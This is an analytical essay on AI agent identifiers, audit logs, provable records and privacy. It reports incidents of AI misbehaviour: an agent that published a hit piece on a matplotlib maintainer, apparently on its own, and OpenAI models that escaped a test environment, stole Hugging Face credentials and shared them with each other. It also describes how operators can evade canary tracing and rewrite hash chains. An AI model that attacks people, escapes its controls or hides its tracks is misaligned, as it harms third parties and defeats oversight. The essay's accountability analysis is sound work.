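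The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with more than 80 web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever those users were. Because OpenAI could find accounts by domain, the court could release everyone else from the order, but the publishers could also single out particular users, including Europeans.

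OpenAI and the publishers also disagreed about which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025), so OpenAI had kept them before the preservation order existed. OpenAI (2025) says in a court filing that the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million and finally agreed to 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search this sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. The publishers wanted the whole sample, although they had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their requests, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI argued that the others could include love letters, questions about immigration status and journalists' investigations, from people who had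 no part in the case.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and Stein affirmed the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even chats without the publishers' content could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Wang found that three safeguards met the privacy concerns: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the parties could do with the data. Stein also rejected a comparison with wiretapped telephone calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that he reasoned that users had disclosed their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. The same reasoning could apply to a person whose agent sends a request to an airline.

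The number of recipients and the amount of data both grew. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) mentions an order to give the same 20 million logs to a second group of plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied text. In July, the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that at the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial.

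OpenAI had its own reasons to keep evidence from its opponents, so its warnings about privacy deserve some skepticism. The logs also went to lawyers under restrictions, without users' names attached. The case is strong evidence that a company can lose control over how long it keeps a log and who reads it, but weaker evidence that users were harmed. An airline sued over its pricing could face a similar demand for every agent's fare searches. If it had never stored the contents of those searches, it would have none to hand over, but it would also have less evidence to defend itself. If it began deleting logs only after the dispute started, it might face the same accusation that OpenAI now faces.

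### Police, governments and large providers

Police and other authorities can also demand records. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* notes that most companies' privacy policies warn users of legal demands, and that even the European Union's strict data protection law lets companies comply with them. A log with both identifiers and contents lets police find out with one search who has been asking about a particular clinic or demonstration. An honest police force can use the same search to find a scammer, but the objection is that the log will still exist when someone less honest asks for it.

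Cooper and colleagues argue that identification makes it easier for governments to control people, and that even the possibility of surveillance can lead people to censor themselves. Agent identifiers could also give governments a means of enforcement, because a provider that can shut down a hijacked agent on every website at once can do the same to a journalist's agent if a government orders it to. As people come to rely on agents for banking, travel and official forms, blocking someone's agent would come close to blocking that person from those services. Number plates, to which agent identifiers have been compared, carry a similar risk, since a camera that reads plates can record everyone who parked near a protest.

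In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They would not necessarily make identity binding compulsory, and it could reveal only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Such a limited disclosure would prevent a shop from learning its customers' names. It would give less protection against a government that decides who may see the rest of the identity information, and a technical standard works the same way in every country that adopts it. A narrower rule would require detailed identifiers only from agents run by businesses and public bodies. In the flight dispute, the agency's agent would then have to identify itself fully, while the traveller's own assistant would not. However, a scammer could evade this rule by calling any agent personal.

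Identifiers could also strengthen the largest providers. Loosemore's checklist for services includes the rule "No signature, no entry". A service must still decide which signers to trust, and it will recognise OpenAI or Google more readily than an unknown company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties can recognise them. A newcomer therefore has to persuade thousands of services to accept its agents, while those services accept an established company's agents by default.

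Recording the name of an agent's provider can also identify people who run their own agents. Millions of ChatGPT users share one signing address, but a self-hosted agent might sign with an address that belongs to one person. Someone who runs an agent at home to keep their affairs away from large companies could end up more exposed to every service than those companies' customers are. To share an address with many other users, they would have to move to a large provider, which would then have the complete record of what they asked for.

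Signatures may still be better than checking network addresses, since a small provider keeps its signed name when its addresses change. Small providers are harmed mainly when services refuse unsigned or unfamiliar agents, and a service can log the identifiers it receives without requiring them for access.

### People harmed by someone else's agent

So far the privacy at stake has mostly been that of people who use agents, but agents can also harm people who never chose to deal with them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect agents to defraud, injure and even kill people, and argue that the law must establish which AI caused the harm before it can hold anyone accountable. If a telephone company keeps no record of the agent behind a scam call, it protects the caller's privacy but makes it harder for the victim to hold anyone accountable.

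Cooper and colleagues also give this side some support, because they count misattribution, in which one person is blamed for another's actions, among the threats to privacy. Their example is a block on a shared network address. They suggest proper authentication, so that the website can attribute an action to the right person. A better identifier can therefore protect someone whose agent shares a cloud network with a spammer's.

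Those who favour small records can answer that a service needn't treat every request alike. It could keep evidence of a payment or a threatening message until the time for complaints has passed, and discard fare searches the same day. It can also limit what any visitor can do. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before any important action, and a way to undo mistakes. Services need these measures anyway, because some agents work inside the user's own browser and may look exactly like the customer. A cap or a confirmation can prevent a loss without identifying anyone. But neither helps a victim who discovers the fraud a month later and wants to know whose agent was responsible. If the service judged the request harmless, it will have deleted the record by then.

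## The case that ordinary logs are not enough and records must be provable

Suppose the airline kept the fullest version of its log entry, which shows that the agency's agent ordered a non-cancellable business-class seat. The agency can reply that the airline wrote and stored the entry itself and wants to keep the fare. An administrator could have changed "economy" to "business" after the complaint arrived, and an ordinary log would not show the change.

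In the internet draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) objects to logs of this kind because their operators can alter them, and wants evidence that a regulator, court or insurer can check without the operator's help. An operator can also leave entries out, which is harder to notice than a change. Even a complete, unaltered log records only one hop of a request, so the airline's log can't show what the traveller asked for.

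A signature covering the whole order would show that the airline hadn't invented it, but couldn't reveal that the airline had deleted another request.

### Records from every party

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, each agent and each service keep separate records of their own behaviour. Requests carry a shared audit context, either in headers or inside an access token. This context includes a number for the whole job, a reference to the preceding event, and the identities of whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for. An auditor, who can belong to an independent organisation, later collects the records and compares what happened with what the user wanted and what each agent was allowed to do. The auditor doesn't have to trust the agent's report of a request, because the service records each request as it arrived.

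The September 2026 revision of their draft has four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | The traveller asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits | The assistant lets the agency's agent spend up to €500 on an economy seat |
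| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The agency's agent places the order with the airline |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The traveller approves a higher limit |

To locate the fault, the auditor follows the request from record to record until it changes. If the traveller asked for a cheap flight but the delegation record has no limit on cabin or price, the assistant failed to pass on the instruction. If the delegation record has the limit, the agency's agent is at fault. The airline's agent is not at fault, because the order it received was for business class. The delegation record therefore decides this case, and the airline could not have written that record.

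Authorisation transition records help when permissions change during a job. In the earlier example, where a company lowered its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, the auditor could replay these records to find which limit applied when the agent agreed to the price.

### The action record, field by field

The draft's sample action record is for a calendar entry. Adapted to the flight, it would look like this:

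| Field | Value for the booking | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id` | act-456 | Lets later records refer to this one |
| `trace_id` | trace-abc | Links all records of the job, whoever keeps them |
| `parent_id` | del-789 | Points to the preceding event, here the handover from the assistant to the agency's agent |
| `timestamp` | 2026-11-14, 10:02:11 UTC | Places the order in time |
| `type` | action | Separates it from the other three types |
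| `actor` | agency.example/run-7f3a | Identifies the agent that acted |
| `on_behalf_of` | traveller-58c2 | Identifies the principal |
| `action` | API call, airline.example, create_booking | Gives the kind of call, its target and the operation |
| `delegation_chain` | traveller-58c2, assistant.example/s91, agency.example/run-7f3a | Lists everyone who passed on authority, in order |
| `authorization` | flights.book, until 11:00 | Shows what the agent was allowed to do, and until when |

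The delegation chain in this record is only a list for tracing. The cryptographic proof of who authorised whom stays in the access token, so an auditor who doubts the list needs the token too.

The sample has no field for the cabin, the price or the outcome. An auditor with only this record would learn that run-7f3a made a booking, but not that it ordered business class. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders and would let a record refer to data by its hash, partly for privacy. Somebody would still have to keep the order itself, so provable records don't remove the need to decide who stores the contents of requests.

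### What a hash chain proves

A hash works as a fingerprint of a record. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an internet draft from August, gives this rule for entry *N*:

`prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))`

JCS writes the previous record in a standard form, so that any two programs get the same fingerprint from it, and hex turns the result into letters and digits. Here is a chain of three entries that the agency might keep, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

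```
entry  time   event                              prev_hash  fingerprint
1      10:01  assistant requests cheapest seat   none       4c1e
2      10:02  agent orders business class        4c1e       9a07
3      10:03  agent reports "booked"             9a07       e52b
```

Anyone can compute the last column from the entries, so it isn't part of them. If the agency later changes "business" to "economy" in entry 2, the fingerprint of that entry becomes 31d8, but entry 3 still contains 9a07, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

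The agency can repair the chain by writing 31d8 into entry 3, which changes the last fingerprint from e52b to, say, 70fc, and everything matches again. Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so a company could rewrite a chain of 10,000 records in roughly a second. Requiring signatures wouldn't prevent this if the company holds the signing key, since rewriting and signing the records would take it about 20 seconds.

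An outsider who noted e52b at 10:04 would catch the rewriting. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source program that builds such chains for AI agents, and explains that the outsider, called a witness, needs to store only the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The program's developer, Brian Kuan, hopes to fund it by running a paid witness service, so he has a financial interest in the argument. The example above nevertheless shows that the argument is correct.

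A witness can't detect an action that the agency never logged. If the agency's software skipped the order at 10:02, the log would go straight from the assistant's request to the report back to the assistant. Every fingerprint would match, and the witness would have counted the same two entries. Emirdag numbers the entries so that a gap reveals a deletion, but an action that was never logged has no number and leaves no gap. The airline's own record of the order would expose the omission, which is a strong reason for every party to keep its own record.

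### Attestation and transparency logs

Kühlewind and Birkholz use attestation to establish whether a record is authentic. In its simplest form, the party that wrote the record signs it. In remote attestation, a stronger form, the computer's hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running, and a separate verifier compares this evidence with the values expected for the approved software. The airline could use remote attestation to show that its usual logging program, in its usual configuration, produced the business-class entry, but this would not stop the airline from deleting the entry if it proved inconvenient.

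A transparency log establishes whether a record existed as claimed. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out how such logs work in a standard that the IETF published in June 2026. They wrote it mainly for software suppliers and compare the process to notarisation. For the airline, it would work like this:

1. The airline signs its record, or a hash of the record if the contents are sensitive.
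2. It sends the result to the log's operator, who checks the signature and applies the log's admission rules.
3. The operator adds it to the end of the log. Nobody can then change, remove or reorder entries without breaking the log's cryptographic proofs.
4. The operator returns a receipt, a signed proof that the record is in the log. Anyone who knows the operator's public key can check it offline.

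If the airline registered its entry at 10:02 and the traveller complained a week later, the airline can't have invented the entry in response to the complaint. Registration after a dispute begins is much weaker evidence. Emirdag proposes that the log reject records that arrive more than five minutes after capture, but the submitting company also supplies the capture time.

A dishonest log operator might show one history to the airline and another to the agency. To catch this, *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) relies on monitors who regularly fetch the operator's signed summary of the log. Two different summaries for the same number of entries prove misbehaviour. But the draft leaves the monitors' exact duties to a later version, and it requires logs to accept only events that concern an agent's identity, such as its creation or suspension, not the agent's requests.

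In Hood's draft, the company that issues an agent's identity also runs the log. Hood argues that agents then can't forge their own records, because they don't hold the company's key. That doesn't protect against a company that wants to hide what its agents did. Emirdag requires an independent log operator and considers the guarantees void if one organisation both writes the records and runs the log.

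Neither attestation nor a transparency log guarantees that a record is true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that registration proves only that the issuer produced a statement, which may be false, and that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. The keeper of an attested record can discard it if nobody has registered it, even if it is genuine. Registration stops an author from retracting a record, but the record may be a lie if it isn't attested. Early registration is useful mainly because it commits each company to a version of events before it knows which details will matter in a dispute.

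### The Agent Audit Trail and TRACE

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail and the TRACE specification apply these techniques in different ways. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would host TRACE, which OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which protects data in a computer's memory even from the company that runs the machine.

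| | Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Agent Audit Trail | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the record | Each party's interactions, actions, delegations and changes in permission | Each step of one agent's session, with inputs and outputs only as hashes | The agent's model, hardware, policy and class of data, with a hash and count of its tool calls |
| Who signs | An auditing service, and sometimes the party that acted | The agent or a separate recorder, if anyone | The system that runs the agent, with a key listed in the record |
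| Who verifies | An auditor, who need not trust the agent | Anyone with the records, plus the public key if there are signatures | A named verifier assesses the hardware evidence, and others can check the record without contacting its issuer |

Each record in the Agent Audit Trail includes the agent's identifier and version, the session, the outcome, and whether the record was written before or after the action. Sharif added the last item because a refusal logged only afterwards doesn't prove that a check stopped anything. If the agency's agent had a rule against business class, a record written before the order would show whether the software applied the rule.

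Sharif lets agents with weak credentials record themselves and recommends a separate recorder for the rest. In the draft's worked example, however, a fictional company, Acme, owns both the payment agent and the gateway that records it, so Acme could alter the gateway's log even though the agent can't. Sharif partly addresses this by recommending that someone other than the agent's operator control an append-only copy, while the operator keeps a searchable one for daily use.

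Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, likens a TRACE record to a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity. The sample in *TRACE v0.1*, a preview from June, lists an Anthropic model, an AMD processor's measurement of the software, the policy version and three tool calls. If the agency issued such a record for run-7f3a, the airline could check which model ran and under which policy. To learn that one of the three calls ordered business class, it would have to ask the agency for the transcript, since the record contains only a hash of it. TRACE is therefore better suited to proving that a company used an approved system than to determining who garbled a request.

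### When a party refuses to record, or several collude

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties. If the airline keeps nothing, the auditor has only the agency's account of the order and can't check it independently. Birkholz and colleagues advise buyers of software to reject statements that don't come with a receipt from a log they trust. A traveller's assistant could likewise avoid airlines that don't issue receipts, but this would work only if enough travellers cared more about receipts than about fares.

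Collusion is harder when more parties keep records. If the agency and the airline agreed to blame the traveller's assistant, the assistant's own record, registered before the dispute, would contradict them. They could still agree on a false account of their exchanges with each other. The traveller would then know that the assistant wasn't at fault, but not which company was.

In Emirdag's simpler design, the company that runs the agent and the operator of the log can collude to fabricate or suppress evidence. For cases where the stakes justify it, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree. This makes collusion less likely, but each extra log adds another organisation to pay and supervise.

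### Which incidents need proof

After the July 2026 attack on its systems, Hugging Face needed a log it could search. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI analysis agents over the log to find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. As the victim, Hugging Face had little reason to falsify the log. A chain with an outside witness might still have been useful, because the intruder had stolen credentials for several internal systems and might have tried to erase its tracks.

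OPAQUE cites the same incident as an argument for TRACE. Poireault quotes the company as saying that documented policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. This is a fair point about OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, because Hugging Face's log couldn't show what restrictions applied inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI worked with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. Such an assessment can explain far more than a signed record, but readers have to trust that the assessors saw everything relevant.

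Proof is most valuable when the keeper of a record could gain by changing it and someone else has to rely on it. Blocking a spamming agent or tracing a fault doesn't usually meet this test, because the service only has to convince itself. A disputed payment does. Emirdag would require provable records for "material actions", which include:

- moving money
- making or changing a contract
- accessing legally protected data
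- making a decision that affects someone's rights or interests
- committing another system to something that is hard to undo.

The business-class booking meets several of the criteria for a material action, while a fare search meets none. But Emirdag also recommends treating any autonomous action with externally observable consequences as material, which would extend the requirement to much of what agents do.

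### What the extra machinery costs

Making records provable takes little computing time or storage. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds to hash and sign a record. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes of storage a day, or at most about 7 gigabytes a year before compression. An outside timestamp takes longer, at 50 to 200 milliseconds, so Sharif suggests requesting timestamps in batches.

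Hash chains can also create a queue. Emirdag's design must finish and sign each record before producing the next, and all running copies of an agent that share an identifier also share a chain. If each record takes 2 milliseconds, one chain could take about 500 records a second. That is plenty for a booking agency but perhaps not for an assistant with a hundred million users, which its provider might have to split into many separately identified agents.

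Deleting an entry also breaks the chain, because the next entry contains its fingerprint. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted entry with a tombstone, a marker that keeps the original fingerprint and gives the reason for the deletion, so a verifier can accept the break. The agency could misuse this by blanking the business-class order and citing a privacy request. The auditor would see that an entry had been deleted, and when, but not what was in it.

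The largest burdens are probably organisational. Somebody independent has to run the logs, and others have to watch them. Companies must protect their signing keys, and Emirdag proposes that they use special hardware and replace the keys every year. The TRACE preview supports only certain Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems, plus a platform called "opaque" by arrangement, so it excludes most people who run an agent on a home computer.

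Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a cheaper option, in which each agent's operator runs its own store and sends its records to the other operator over their existing connection. If the agency and the airline exchanged records of the order at 10:02, neither could later change its version without contradicting the copy the other held. This option requires more trust in the two companies than an independent store would, and it doesn't protect the traveller if they collude. For a dispute over one plane ticket, stronger proof may not be worth the expense.

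## Whether full identifiers help find who is responsible

A genuine record may not lead to the responsible party. Services already log the time and network address of each request, and supporters of fuller logs assume that a full identifier leads to the responsible party when these don't. The identifier is worth the loss of privacy only if it adds something to the existing data.

How much it adds depends largely on how busy the provider is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the travel agency's agents send the airline 40 requests a second from shared addresses, and that the two companies' clocks may differ by up to 2 seconds either way. The airline asks who placed the order it logged at 10:02:11. The agency has to consider everything it sent between 10:02:09 and 10:02:13:

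`40 requests per second × 4 seconds = 160 candidate requests`

An honest instance identifier, such as run-7f3a, leaves one session.

Other data can also shorten the list. If the clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, only eight candidates remain. If one request in 80 is an order and the rest are searches, the 160 requests include about two orders, and the route and cabin would probably tell them apart. The contents can partly replace the identifier if the agency logged what its agents sent. An agency that sends one request a minute doesn't need an identifier. The identifier helps most when the provider is large and the request looks like many others.

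This calculation also depends on the airline knowing which company to ask. If the address belongs to a rented cloud machine or a home connection, the airline may not be able to identify the company.

### Tracing an agent without an identifier

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron and colleagues try to find the operator of an agent that carries no identifier. The operator is the company or person that deployed the agent and holds the account for its language model.

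Since the vendor that hosts the model can't easily tell which session a victim is complaining about, they put something distinctive in front of the agent and then have the vendor look for it in its logs. They call this marker a canary, and the procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the marker in content that the agent will read. It could be a reference code like RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
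2. The authority notes when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The authority doesn't see other customers' sessions.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions and looks up their accounts. It can warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result to the authority.

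An exact code works only if it reaches the model unchanged, and an operator who wants to avoid detection can run software that rewrites all incoming text first. To catch these operators, Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood and habits of speech, or the purpose and layout of a web page. Each marker is common, so the authority secretly picks a few from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of those few. The operator may know the list but not which markers the authority picked. Removing everything on the list would also remove information that the agent needs for its task.

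The authority must be able to reach the agent, which is easy if the agent answers messages. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant markers there. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

### How well the method worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on real web pages with added codes, and on a hacking agent that attempted 15 security puzzles. When the operator did nothing to evade detection, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a puzzle server's response. Codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when software condensed the page before the agent read it. Even when a language model did the condensing, codes in the best visible positions remained more than 60% of the time.

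The markers based on meaning gave less certain results. This table gives the results with five markers per session:

| Setting | Markers needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

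In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the whole list of possible markers and rewrites each one it finds. This worked well on conversations, which are short and contain each marker in only a few places. It was much less effective against nine markers, lowering recovery only from 100% to 84.7% while doubling the length of the messages and removing more than a quarter of the names and numbers. The operator could instead discard any input that contains suspiciously many items on the list. In the tests, this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations and more than 40% of ordinary web pages and hacking sessions.

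Even a small percentage of false matches can be a problem, because a vendor may have to search many sessions. Rates of 1.5% and 10.6% give about two and 17 false matches among 160 sessions, but 1,500 and 10,600 among 100,000. A stricter test that required six of seven markers cut the false matches on web pages to 0.23% but found only 76.7% of the marked pages. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat matches as leads for someone to review before acting. They also caution that their marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked ones easier to detect. None of the experiments used a real vendor's logs.

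For operators who aren't hiding, though, the exact codes are reliable and take little effort to use, and a service may not need to plant one. Chocron and colleagues accept as a marker any text the agent read that is long enough to be unique within the time window. The airline's booking reference would probably qualify. The airline sends one back with every order, so it could ask for a trace of the business-class order weeks later, if it had kept its response and the vendor had kept the model's inputs. This supports keeping contents, but it makes identifiers look less necessary.

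The method relies on vendors to store their customers' inputs, link them to accounts and search them honestly. If a vendor has deleted its logs, or has agreed never to store a customer's data, it has nothing to search. If an airline doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, every vendor has to be asked. The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

An instance identifier also depends on somebody else's log, since run-7f3a means nothing until the agency looks it up. But with the identifier, the airline knows which company to ask, and the company knows which session to look for. The disadvantage is that every agent has to include it in every request, whereas a marker exposes only the agents that somebody has a reason to investigate.

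### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 well-known agents and found that 21 had no documented default practice of telling users or third parties that they are AI. Only seven had published User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used User-Agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local networks, so they looked like people browsing. One, the ChatGPT agent, signed its requests.

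The researchers read documents and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may identify themselves even though the documents don't mention it. The figures are also dated. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, Google added that name to its public list of web fetchers on 20 March 2026, and it now signs some of its agents' requests. But a published name or signature identifies only a company or product, so the airline would still have 160 candidates.

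A service can also find it hard to tell how many agents visit without identifying themselves. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) examined the logs of one small website. Nearly all the verified requests from AI assistants came from ChatGPT. Claude accounted for under 0.2%, and no request under the name of Perplexity's assistant passed verification. The site's owner can't tell from this whether Perplexity's assistant never visited or visited without verifiable identification.

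Many websites refuse agents that identify themselves, which gives agents a practical reason to hide their identity. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent otherwise identical requests under different names to about 4,700 popular sites in October. With the Chrome request as the baseline, 21.2% of the sites refused the request sent as ChatGPT's fetcher, 5.7% refused the one sent as an unknown research bot, and 0.5% refused the one sent as Firefox.

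The sites were mostly refusing agents whose identity was unproven. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real fetcher visit pages that had refused their imitation of it, and the real fetcher received 77% of them. A large company with known IP addresses can therefore identify its agents and lose little access, but an independent developer who does the same may lose access to a fifth of popular sites. When the imitation agents identified themselves as Chrome instead, 61% of the refusals disappeared. If services want accurate identifiers in their logs, they have to stop penalising agents for supplying them, or give small developers an affordable way to prove who they are.

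### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an agent that didn't identify itself concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. The complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was doing the shopping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

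*The 2025 AI Agent Index* records Perplexity's general position that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. On this view, a shop has no more right to know about a customer's AI assistant than about a friend who helps the customer choose a kettle.

A district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon's refusal mattered even if customers had given the assistant permission. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the district court's order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law against computer hacking because the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* quotes the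 court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, agreed that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The court was considering who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whether agents should identify themselves.

Amazon already knew which customer's account had placed each order, so it didn't need an agent identifier to find the customer. But Amazon said it wasn't told when software was acting for the customer. If Perplexity's assistant ordered the wrong kettle, Amazon could find the buyer immediately but might not realise that the mistake was Perplexity's. For services whose customers log in, an agent identifier is more useful for working out where the fault lies than for identifying the customer.

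### An operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had no account or contract with the agent's operator. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), he closed a code change proposed by a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Its profile suggested that it ran on OpenClaw, a program people use to run their own agents, but did not reveal its owner.

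In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used public GitHub data to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The data was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't help identify the operator. Shambaugh publicly asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs.

The operator eventually came forward, but only anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces Shambaugh's follow-up, which gives the operator's account. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator claimed to have supervised it only loosely and denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent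 had acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a person had only pretended to be an AI. Without logs beyond the GitHub activity, outsiders couldn't determine which of these had happened.

This case weakens the argument for fuller identifiers. The agent had a stable account name, and anyone could read the full contents of its posts and code, but these led only to the agent and not to a person. A fuller identifier would have helped only if somebody had checked the operator's identity and linked it to the agent, as Chan and colleagues propose with identity binding. Chocron and colleagues' method might have worked better, since the agent read and answered comments on GitHub. Using models from several companies would have made it harder to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, but a match at any one company could have led to an account.

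### How two companies' records identified OpenAI

Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Four days later, while investigating its own models' behaviour, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the models had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI computer system and the same outside account. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

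The companies made the connection by comparing ordinary details in their records, without an agent identifier. The match depended on both companies keeping detailed records, and on OpenAI noticing a problem and getting in touch. It would have been much harder if the operator had wanted to stay hidden.

A rule requiring identifiers would probably not have made it faster to find who was responsible. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the models off the open internet, so it had no reason to label their requests to outside websites. A provider can attach identifiers only to traffic that passes through systems it controls, so an agent that escapes those systems sends requests without identifiers.

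### Honest failures, careless operators and deliberate abuse

Identifiers are most reliable when nobody is trying to hide. If the travel agency's agent misreads an order, the agency has a business reputation to protect and has probably signed the request. The identifier then saves the agency from sorting through 160 candidates, though the time and contents of the order might have been enough without it.

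Identifiers may make the most difference when operators are careless. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured agent that monitors prices and sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service. The service doesn't know how to reach the operator, who is unaware of the problem. If the agent's software attaches contact details by default, the service can reach the operator the same day. The default matters because someone who doesn't watch their agent is unlikely to set up an identifier for it. MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have supervised the agent poorly but taken steps to remain anonymous, so even a good default might not have identified them.

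People who use agents for deliberate abuse will leave the identifier out, invent one or steal one. Vendor logs can still catch some of them, because abusers often want the best models too. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. They accept that investigators can already trace individual cases through platform records, payments and court orders. But they worry that each case takes a separate investigation, and that agents could cause incidents faster than investigators can work.

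### Forged, stolen and missing identifiers

A forged identifier is worse than none, because it directs suspicion at someone innocent. Bandara and colleagues therefore want agents to sign the identity headers they propose, so that services can check the signatures against a public registry of keys. If the agency signed a request containing a false run number, the signature would still identify the agency, and the airline would know whom to hold responsible.

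Signatures and passwords don't help identify who made a request when an attacker has the real ones. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with each other. An investigator who looked only at account names could have first suspected customers whose credentials had leaked. The service can still use the names to determine whose access to revoke and which other actions to examine.

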